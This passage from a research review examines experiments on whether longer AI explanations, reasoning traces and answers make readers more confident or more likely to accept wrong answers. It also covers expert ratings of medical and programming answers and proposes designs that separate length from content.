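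The later version had 60 participants for each of these two models instead of 40. The researchers also added the bare statements and 59 participants who judged GPT-4o's trivia answers, then combined all the data to test the effect of length. A modest effect missed among 40 people could well show up among 179, so the two versions don't necessarily conflict. But the combined test doesn't show whether longer explanations raised confidence for each model, or whether the effect came mainly from one model or one level of certainty, as it did in the preprint.

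The evidence that longer explanations increased user confidence is therefore weaker than the unqualified claim in the later version's summary suggests. The researchers have strong evidence that readers trust an answer more when it comes with a reason, but their evidence that a longer explanation adds some further confidence comes from one combined comparison. The preprint gives grounds to expect that this increase depends on what the explanation contains. It does not refute the later finding, because a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 1 is inconclusive and Steyvers and colleagues do not give the exact values for GPT-3.5.

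### Shallow reading or lack of knowledge

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people "were processing the explanations at a shallow level" and used simple cues such as overall length. They cite the experiments on the number of arguments and the padded peer reviews as similar findings. The payment in the multiple-choice experiments gives some support to this conclusion. Participants received $8 at about $12 an hour, which allows about a minute for each of the 40 questions. In that time they had to read a difficult problem and its explanation, rate the answer and choose one themselves, and few people could work through an unfamiliar physics argument that quickly.

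Yet readers who studied every word could have produced the same results. The long explanations contained more reasons, and a reader who finds no fault in them has some cause to be more confident. If the model's explanations are as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones, this careful reader will become more confident in both without getting better at telling them apart.

Participants also had little knowledge to help them find faults in the explanations. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling it made them less accurate on average. In an earlier study that Steyvers and colleagues cite, people without specialist training scored about 35% on similar questions, where guessing would give 25%. Someone who doesn't know the relevant law of physics will find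 it hard to notice that an explanation cites the wrong one, however closely they read.

In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, length swayed the students who knew least about the topic. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate how well they would do on each subject, but used the estimates only to compare overall performance. For GPT-3.5, participants who expected to score above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the data gave no evidence of a real difference. Such self-ratings may be a poor measure of actual knowledge. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) later suggested that non-experts might be especially open to superficial features such as length. That is plausible, but the 2025 experiments do not test it, since the effect of length was not reported separately for more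 and less knowledgeable readers.

Besides running a test that adds only padding, researchers could measure reading times or ask questions about the content to see whether length has less effect on people who read more closely.

Steyvers and colleagues average confidence over right and wrong answers. The unchanged AUC is consistent with confidence rising by a similar amount for both, which would mean that readers also believe more of the wrong answers. But it doesn't show how much confidence in wrong answers rose. The study also doesn't show how many more wrong answers readers would have accepted, because participants gave probabilities and did not have to decide whether to believe an answer. Measuring how often readers accept wrong answers requires an experiment that varies both length and correctness, as the workshop paper *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) sets out to do.

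### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since readers respond strongly to certainty wording, Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if the wording reflected the model's confidence. Under their rule for GPT-3.5, an answer gets the "not sure" wording if the model's confidence is 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" if it is between 65% and 75%, and "sure" if it is above 75%.

They simulated this system with the ratings from Experiment 2 rather than testing it on new participants. They kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match the rule. If GPT-3.5's confidence in an answer was 40%, for example, they kept the ratings from people who had read that it was "not sure". The table compares these ratings with those for default explanations. A lower ECE and a higher AUC are better.

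| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. For GPT-3.5, it closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on these same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, both still better than with default explanations.

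A further experiment with 81 participants supports the result. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, so the reasons could stay largely the same. The rewritten explanations of the carts, for example, repeat the default one almost word for word between a new opening and a new ending. Matching the wording to the model's confidence raised the AUC to 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2. It seems that a few words that accurately convey the model's certainty can help readers more than a longer explanation does.

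Matched wording improved participants' judgements but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. A reader who learns that the model has low confidence in option A still has to choose between B, C and D, and these participants seldom knew enough to do so. Outside an experiment, a reader could look the answer up or ask someone. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) in which reliable statements of uncertainty could improve people's accuracy on a task.

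Matched wording also reproduces any errors in the model's confidence. When a model is confident but wrong, its answer will sound certain, and readers will tend to believe it. The simulation also does not show whether matched wording makes readers less sensitive to length, because the researchers combined the three lengths when they applied the rule.

Applying the rule requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies often do not provide to outside developers. Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler, but Steyvers and Peters note that a model's stated confidence usually separates right from wrong answers less well than its internal probabilities do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their step-by-step explanations, regardless of their quality. Explanations worded to match such figures would present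 the model as sure almost every time.

The way a system displays uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing a single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer, which is closer to what Steyvers and colleagues simulated, made people less confident in their own final answers. When the display showed uncertainty about the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking the answer themselves.

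## Whether more text leads people to accept wrong AI answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident readers were in an answer, not whether they accepted it. In three later experiments, people judged whether an AI answer was right, with results for wrong answers reported separately. They compared explanations with bare answers, long reasoning traces with short summaries, and AI outputs of 42 to 150 words. In all three experiments, something besides length also changed.

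### Answers with and without an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the tasks, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT could give, the more they could rely on the answer.

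The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong on four of them. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers came in four forms: alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each form. Every question had two possible answers, so participants who agreed with Theta when it was wrong had accepted a wrong answer.

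Adding an explanation made an answer much longer. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil is about a dozen words alone and about 85 with its explanation. The explanation cites population figures and then repeats the conclusion. Most of the added text is elaboration, so the comparison measures the effect of giving reasons as well as the effect of length.

| Form of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
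|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With sources, the increases were 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found clear statistical evidence for the 11-point increase (p = .002) but do not report a separate test for the 4.6-point increase, which has a margin of error of about six points. Combining the two comparisons for wrong answers gives an increase of about seven points, with a margin of error of about five. Explanations therefore probably led people to accept more wrong answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

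Without explanations, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. The researchers took the questions from two children's books of surprising facts and kept those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Many of the wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones. Participants already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without explanations, so adding explanations had little room to raise the figure. Explanations might have a larger effect on questions where the wrong answer looks doubtful at first. At least one of the "right" answers, that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, is also debatable, since according to its own explanation the individual components may not be moving parts.

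Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations raised the average rating from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong answers and from 2.58 to 5.52 for right ones, so participants found explained wrong answers about as well justified as explained right ones. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of responses that prompted a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. In ordinary use, some of the unasked questions might have exposed the error.

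### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources also add text, but they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0 points when the answer had no explanation and by 5.9 points when it had one. Acceptance of right answers rose slightly. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% when they opened none and about 80% when the answer had no links. Clicking was voluntary, so people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to click. Participants clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = .086).

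The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages that mostly gave accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links would probably not help and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but showing sources alone is not always the best choice. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would give the correct final answer 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with sources and an explanation. The explanation would lead them to accept more wrong answers, but also more right ones, which are far more common.

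Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as over 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. The contradictions arose by chance, and the researchers did not add or remove any, so the difference may partly be because the wrong answers to those three questions were less believable.

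Kim and colleagues expected that most people could notice these contradictions, since they had asked ChatGPT to keep each response within 180 words and the topics required no special knowledge. They add that a contradiction might have little effect in a long, complex response. Length could then lead people to accept more wrong answers by making the errors harder to notice, even if nobody took length as a sign of quality.

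### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Palod and colleagues compared two explanations that differ greatly in length but come from the same reasoning. A reasoning trace is the text that some language models produce before they answer, and it often includes false starts and repeated checks. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users something closer to a summary.

The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the exam problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer, and a second saw an argument in its favour. A third saw the full trace from the model DeepSeek R1, and a fourth saw a summary of that trace, written by a second model that was told to stay under 250 words. A fifth saw arguments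 for and against the answer, up to 250 words for each side.

| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
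| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People shown the full trace accepted 3 percentage points more of the wrong answers than people shown the summary, and 9 points more of the right ones, so false trust was slightly lower with the trace. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The data are compatible with the longer text having no effect on how often people accept wrong answers, or a sizeable effect in either direction.

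False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, although Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with giving no explanation. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge. The table shows almost the same rate of false trust with traces as with no explanation, so there is little sign that traces made people accept more wrong answers.

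The trace and the summary also differ in readability. In one printed example, a calculus problem, the trace contains a rule about symmetric functions, a question about whether the rule always holds, another derivation of it and, at the end, notes on how to format the answer. The summary contains only the main steps. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated summaries of R1's traces as easier to interpret than the traces themselves. A reader might trust a trace because it is long or because it includes checks of the work, or might give up on it because it is hard to follow.

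Some readers may have found the trace persuasive and others off-putting, and these reactions could cancel out in the averages. Participants said the trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 64.0% for the summary and 83.0% for the one-sided argument. They judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the time when they did not. However, some participants may have called the trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

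### Arguments for and against an answer

Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, 46.9% compared with 58.0% for the one-sided argument, even though the two-sided explanation could be up to twice as long. If length alone decided what people believed, they should have accepted more wrong answers with the longer text. However, half of the two-sided explanation gave them reasons to doubt the answer.

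Participants who saw the two-sided explanation accepted right answers about 7 percentage points more often, and wrong answers about 7 points less often, than those who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues describe it as the only form that improved both rates, but in their results the summary did too, by about 6 and 3 points. Judgements were correct 60.4% of the time with the two-sided explanation, the same as with the trace, and 53.8% of the time with the answer alone. The researchers compare the two-sided explanation to peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding.

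These results are promising but uncertain. The 11-point difference in acceptance of wrong answers between the one-sided and two-sided explanations has a margin of error of about 14 points. The advantage also varied with how well participants thought they could solve a problem. When they said they could not solve it, false trust was 53.6% with the one-sided explanation, 45.9% with the two-sided one and 43.9% with the full trace. When they thought they might solve it with more time, false trust was similar with the one-sided and two-sided explanations, at 37.3% and 35.7%. Each of these percentages comes from only part of an already small group.

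The arguments against an answer may also have little to do with whether it is wrong. In the calculus example, the AI's answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as getting the sign of an integral wrong, without identifying any in the AI's solution. General warnings like this can make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants accepted right answers 6 percentage points less often with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided argument. As with sources, this drop matters more when the AI is usually right. At these acceptance rates, people judging an AI that is right 95% of the time would be correct about 72% of the time with one-sided arguments and 67% with two-sided ones.

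### The claim that medium length is best

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, by Natalie Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP, reports the only one of the three experiments designed to study length. The researchers expected medium-length outputs to work best, partly because an earlier study found that people learned more from taking notes with a moderate amount of AI help than with a lot. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT outputs on questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. A typical question gives a statement about free speech and asks whether a certain assumption is necessary for it to be true. Each output analysed the question step by step and ended with a yes or no.

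Eight outputs were correct and seven contained an error. The researchers sorted all 15 by word count and called the lowest third short, the middle third medium and the highest third long. By their model's estimates, participants caught 25% of wrong outputs when short, 54% when medium and 31% when long. The table converts these figures to acceptance rates.

| Length of output | Wrong outputs accepted (95% interval) | Right outputs accepted (95% interval) |
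|---|---|---|
| Short | 75.5% (57.8–87.3%) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7%) |
| Medium | 45.8% (28.7–63.8%) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6%) |
| Long | 69.3% (50.9–83.1%) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7%) |

Friedman and colleagues describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot" that gives readers enough structure without overwhelming them. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 30 points lower with medium outputs than with short ones, which is a large difference. It was 23.5 points higher with long outputs than with medium ones, but the evidence for this difference is weaker because its margin of error is about 25 points. Long outputs led to slightly fewer wrong acceptances than short ones, so the results don't support the idea that acceptance rises steadily with length.

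ChatGPT wrote one output for each question, and the researchers did not assign its length, so no question appeared with both a short and a long output. Some questions may need more explanation than others, and some errors are easier to spot. If the medium group happened to contain the errors that were easier to spot, the results would look the same even if length had no effect.

This is a serious possibility because there were so few errors. The seven wrong outputs were split among three length groups, so at least one group had no more than two, and the paper does not report how many each group had. Suppose the medium group had two, and 20 of the 24 participants spotted one error while only six spotted the other. Participants would then have caught 54% of the errors in that group, mostly because one of them was easy to see.

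The statistical model accounts for differences in question difficulty, but with so few wrong outputs at each length, it cannot reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the questions. It does not account for some participants being more inclined than others to accept any output, so the intervals for the individual rates are probably too narrow.

The way the researchers introduced errors may also have favoured medium-length outputs. They changed only the final conclusion, so the reasoning in each wrong output supported one answer and the conclusion gave the other. One participant wrote, "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". This contradiction might be unclear in a very short analysis and hard to spot in a long one. Medium outputs could therefore be best for noticing contradictions but not for noticing other errors.

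When a language model gets a question wrong, its explanation often supports the wrong answer. In the cart example from Steyvers and colleagues, a false law of physics supports a correct answer. Readers cannot detect either error by comparing the reasoning with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in the reasoning and found that people had the most trouble detecting missing steps. Trust mostly followed whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. It is not yet known whether missing steps are easier to notice in short or long explanations.

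Participants in this study had to say whether the whole output was correct, including its reasoning and its conclusion. Someone who approved of the reasoning but overlooked the last line could have answered yes without believing the wrong conclusion. Acceptance may therefore not mean quite the same here as in the experiment with Theta, where participants had to give their own answer.

### How large the effect could be

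The table gives the change in how often people accepted wrong answers in each comparison, with rough 95% intervals calculated from the published rates, sample sizes and intervals. A positive number means people accepted wrong answers more often when there was more text.

| Comparison | Change in percentage points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation or none, general knowledge | +7 | +2 to +11 |
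| One-sided argument or none, exam problems | +4 | −10 to +18 |
| Full trace or summary, exam problems | +3 | −11 to +17 |
| Long or short output, critical thinking | −6 | −28 to +16 |
| Long or medium output, critical thinking | +24 | −1 to +48 |

The first two comparisons are between an explanation and no explanation, so they include the effect of giving any reasons at all. The comparison of traces with summaries comes closer to measuring the effect of lengthening an explanation. Its interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 17. The intervals for the exam problems may be somewhat too narrow, because they treat several judgements by one person as independent.

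More text seems more likely to increase acceptance of wrong answers by a little than by a lot. In the experiment with Theta, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points. Padding an existing explanation would probably add less, since the reader has already seen the reasons. The two or three points of extra confidence estimated from the study by Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a small effect. However, Theta's wrong answers were so believable that explanations could not raise acceptance much, and its explanations were far shorter than many reasoning traces. Neither result rules out a larger effect with very long text or with answers that people initially doubt.

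### A test that keeps the content fixed

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment with human readers that varied both length and correctness while keeping the content fixed, either for ordinary explanations or long reasoning traces. Friedman and colleagues propose such a test, with outputs of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

Research on the models suggests how to build the answers for an experiment with readers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared longer and shorter traces that followed the same reasoning plan. Without that control, one model's longer traces were more often wrong, because they came disproportionately from harder problems. With the plan fixed, length was almost unrelated to accuracy in models trained to reason. An experiment with readers could use similar pairs and show each person only one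 version of each. Every right and every wrong answer would then appear at every length, so the longer answers would no longer come disproportionately from harder questions. The wrong answers would need errors in the reasoning as well as in the conclusion.

If people accept 50% of wrong answers with a short explanation and 55% with a long one, such an experiment would need roughly 1,600 judgements of wrong answers at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about sixteen times as many as Palod and colleagues collected for each kind of explanation.

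## Expert ratings of medical and programming answers

In several medical studies, specialists gave longer AI answers higher scores, even though experts can check what an answer says and so should be less swayed by its length than readers who know little about the subject. The researchers did not control answer length, so the longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more of what a good answer needs.

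### Hip replacement answers compared with a guideline

In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) asked five AI systems the same 26 questions between November 2024 and February 2025. Each question came from one recommendation in a German guideline on when to replace an arthritic hip, and the text of that recommendation served as the reference answer. Three orthopaedic surgeons, who did not know which system had written which answer, agreed on two scores for each of the 130 answers.

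| System | Average words | Average accuracy (1–4) | Average comprehensiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus Premium | 32 | 2.54 | 3.04 |
| Gemini Advanced | 40 | 3.08 | 3.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 3.27 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 3.62 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 3.69 | 4.31 |

The order of the systems is the same in all three columns. Their makers have since retired or replaced several of these versions, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

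The researchers also compared individual answers to the same question. Each doubling of the word count was associated with 16.2 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating (95% interval 6.8 to 38.7) and 33.5 times the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating (13.2 to 85.0).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. If a short answer has a 20% chance of an "excellent" accuracy score, its odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. For an answer twice as long, the odds would be 16.2 times as high, or 4.05, which is a probability of about 80%. The longer answer would therefore be about four times as likely to get the top score, not 16 times. At the ends of the odds ratio's interval, the probability would be 63% or 91%.

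The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 26 questions, with five answers to each and one coarse score per answer. The surgeons also rated 106 of the 130 answers good or excellent for accuracy and only three poor, which left few low scores to compare with the high ones. Doubling the length is also a large change for these answers, since even GPT-4o wrote only 2.4 times as much as Consensus Premium on average. For an answer 20% longer, the estimate implies about twice the odds of a higher accuracy rating (roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times).

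Differences between the systems could explain some of this relation. GPT-4o may know more about hip surgery than Consensus Premium and also write more, in which case its answers would score higher even if the surgeons ignored length. When Alalman and colleagues adjusted for the system, the odds ratio fell to 10.3 for accuracy (3.6 to 29.7) and 26.9 for comprehensiveness (9.1 to 79.1), so these differences explain only part of the relation. But a system may also write more on the questions it knows more about, and this adjustment cannot remove that effect.

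Alalman and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it cannot show that longer answers cause higher ratings. They warn of a "length halo effect", in which the amount of text itself raises the comprehensiveness score. The wording of the scales may also favour longer answers. The top comprehensiveness score requires extensive, nuanced information, and the top accuracy score requires that an answer need no clarification. A brief answer with no false statements could therefore lose a point for accuracy for leaving something unexplained.

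They point out that GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4o for accuracy with 20% fewer words, which suggests that length alone does not determine the ratings. The comparison is too imprecise to support this strongly. GPT-4o's answers were about 25% longer, so based on the estimate for length, they should have roughly 2.5 times the odds of a higher rating. The measured odds ratio between the two systems was 1.47, with an interval from 0.23 to 9.21, which is compatible with both the predicted effect of length and no effect.

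### Retina answers written by doctors and chatbots

In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025) used 20 questions that viewers had posted on a Brazilian YouTube channel about eye disease. Four doctors and four chatbots answered them in Portuguese. Two other retina specialists then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for quality (mainly accuracy) and from 1 to 3 for completeness. The doctors' answers had a median length of 47 words, and the chatbots' medians ranged from 98 to 240.

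Across all the answers, word count correlated with quality at 0.36. This came mainly from the doctors' answers, where the correlation was 0.37 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.50). Within the individual chatbots, it was between 0.04 and 0.19 and never statistically significant. Completeness correlated more strongly with length, at 0.54 overall and 0.40 among the doctors' answers.

Some of the doctors' lowest-scoring answers were short because they contained almost no information, and a short answer like that can deserve its low score. A viewer wrote that his father had bleeding in his eyes and had given up laser treatment because of the pain. One doctor suggested a consultation, thanked him for the comment and asked him to share the channel's videos. That answer got a 1. A 14-year-old who had pointed a laser at his own eye was told only to see an ophthalmologist, and that answer got a 4.

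A long answer could also get a low rating. One of the specialists gave a 1 to Claude 3's answer on whether stress can cause retinal detachment. The answer spent more than 120 words (in the English translation) explaining how stress raises the pressure in the eye and recommending meditation and exercise.

Bulla and colleagues suggest that the overall relation may exist because longer answers explain more or because the raters unconsciously associated length with quality. They also note that the chatbots' scores varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Each chatbot had only 40 ratings, so even the highest chatbot correlation, 0.19, has an interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.47. The data don't show that the raters treated length differently in the two kinds of answer.

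The raters correctly identified 96% of the doctors' answers as human, so the blinding largely failed for that group. Because the chatbots wrote more, a general preference for chatbots could have contributed to the overall correlation between length and score. That preference could not easily explain why the doctors' longer answers also scored higher than their shorter ones.

### Longer answers that scored no higher

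Kara and Işık found a different result with more recent chatbots in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026). They collected 90 answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. Three neurosurgeons rated the answers independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Longer answers were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.02) and tended to be rated slightly lower for completeness (−0.22) and overall quality (−0.24). Claude's answers averaged 462 words and GPT-5.2's averaged 294, yet their average completeness scores were 3.81 and 3.80 out of 4.

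The shortest of these answers had 227 words, while the longest in the hip study had 133. Extra words may raise ratings only until an answer covers the essentials. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differed in topics, raters and scales. Kara and Işık also told the chatbots to mention warning signs, so even the shorter answers were likely to include them.

Their scales also penalised wordiness, since raters had to mark an answer down for relevance if it contained unnecessary information, and relevance counted towards overall quality. Raters gave the maximum accuracy score of 4 in 77% of individual ratings, which left little room for any relation with length to appear. The three neurosurgeons also often disagreed, and that noise would hide a modest effect in either direction.

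*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on drug therapy, reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT with shorter answers (a median of 77 words against 186). However, the three evaluators recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers as AI-generated, so they may have marked those answers down for that reason.

Clinicians choosing between two AI answers tend to pick the longer one, but length may not be the reason. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes on a website where clinicians enter a medical question and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After the researchers accounted for which models had written the answers and for formatting such as bold text and lists, a standard increase in relative length raised the odds of winning by about 13%, with an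 interval from 7% lower to 38% higher. Bold text had a clearer effect, favouring the answer that used more of it.

Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. Some wanted less text, including one who called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and asked for a brief one. Wu and colleagues infer that clinicians who praise detail mean more than the amount of text.

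Wu and colleagues also report that clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on a pair of answers. Two answers of typical length total well over 1,000 words, which take most people several minutes to read. Many clinicians must have skimmed, unless they read much of the text as it appeared on the screen. The votes don't show which answer was right, and Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may have favoured some persuasive wrong answers.

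SciArena is a platform where people vote on AI answers that draw on scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports less length bias in these votes than on other platforms. A later analysis of the votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), estimates that length lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### One human answer and one AI answer

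Some comparisons of human and AI answers cannot isolate the effect of length because the answers also differ in other ways. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), 224 people in Germany read two replies to one question from an online health forum. A physiotherapist's reply had about 55 words in two short paragraphs and recommended a back care programme without naming any exercises. ChatGPT-4's reply had about 290 words under three numbered headings and gave instructions for specific exercises.

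About 86% of the participants rated the AI answer higher than the human one for empathy, and 87% rated it higher for ease of understanding. Three physiotherapists who assessed the content rated the AI answer higher for clinical accuracy. Their median score for comprehensiveness was 5 out of 5 for the AI answer and 2 for the human one.

The two replies differed in their source, length, structure and advice, and everyone read the human one first. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how much of the preference was due to length and structure. The study used only one question and one reply of each kind, so no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of these differences. Most participants were not experts, but 37% had a degree in a health-related field, and the researchers found no clear sign that this group judged the replies differently.

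The largest difference was in how appropriate people found the length, where 87% favoured the AI answer. They may have thought 55 words too few for the question. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. On average, they found the doctors' answers somewhat too short (2.4) and the AI answers slightly too long (3.4).

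### ChatGPT's answers to programming questions

Programmers can often check an answer by running the code, a better test than most readers have. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They used the free version of the time, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rate is out of date.

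They classed 77% of ChatGPT's answers as verbose, meaning that an answer was repetitive, strayed from the question or included information not needed to understand the solution. This definition captures padding better than a word count does. The answers were only moderately longer than the accepted human ones, averaging 266 tokens against 214.

Twelve people with programming experience, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for up to eight questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Participants had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow. They still failed to recognise that ChatGPT's wrong answers were wrong 39% of the time.

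Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. They chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve mentioned comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions and explanations that seemed logical and insightful. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between knowing a topic and catching the errors, but twelve people are too few to rule one out. Participants who preferred ChatGPT's style liked its polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying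 to teach me something".

These results don't show that participants trusted an answer because it was long. They rated ChatGPT's answers as less concise than the human ones and about equally comprehensive, and they usually preferred the human answer. Seven of them used length as a clue to which answer came from ChatGPT, so a long answer could have made them more suspicious. Their explanations for missing errors suggest that apparent completeness and clear writing persuaded them more than length did.

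### Separating coverage from length

Longer answers in these studies may have received higher ratings because they covered more of what the question called for, because length itself raised the rating, or both. The uninformative replies from the retina doctors fit the first explanation, as does the finding that length brought no advantage among the longer answers about spinal surgery. The peer-review trial supports the second, because expert judges gave padded reviews higher scores even though the padding added no new criticism.

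To separate the effects of coverage and length, researchers would have to vary them independently. For example, if a guideline recommendation contained four points, they could write four error-free answers to the same question.

| | 40 words | 80 words |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the four points | A | B |
| All four points | C | D |

B and D would repeat the content of A and C, respectively, in more words. Experts would be rewarding length if they rated B above A and D above C, and coverage if they rated C above A and D above B. The most direct test is between B and C, because B is longer but C is more complete. Since every statement in all four answers is true, a higher accuracy score for B than for A would be a particularly clear sign of length bias.

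The experts should each see one version and rate it independently, so that the researchers can measure how far they agree.

A simpler study could use the hip replacement answers, which Alalman and colleagues offer to share on request. Researchers could split the answers into single statements and shuffle them, so that experts could not see how long each full answer was. The experts would then mark which guideline points each statement covers and whether it is true. If longer answers had originally received higher scores than shorter ones with the same points and errors, coverage could not fully explain the difference. The longer answers might still have been clearer or better organised, and only an experiment with rewritten answers could control for that.

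## Whether longer AI answers are more often correct

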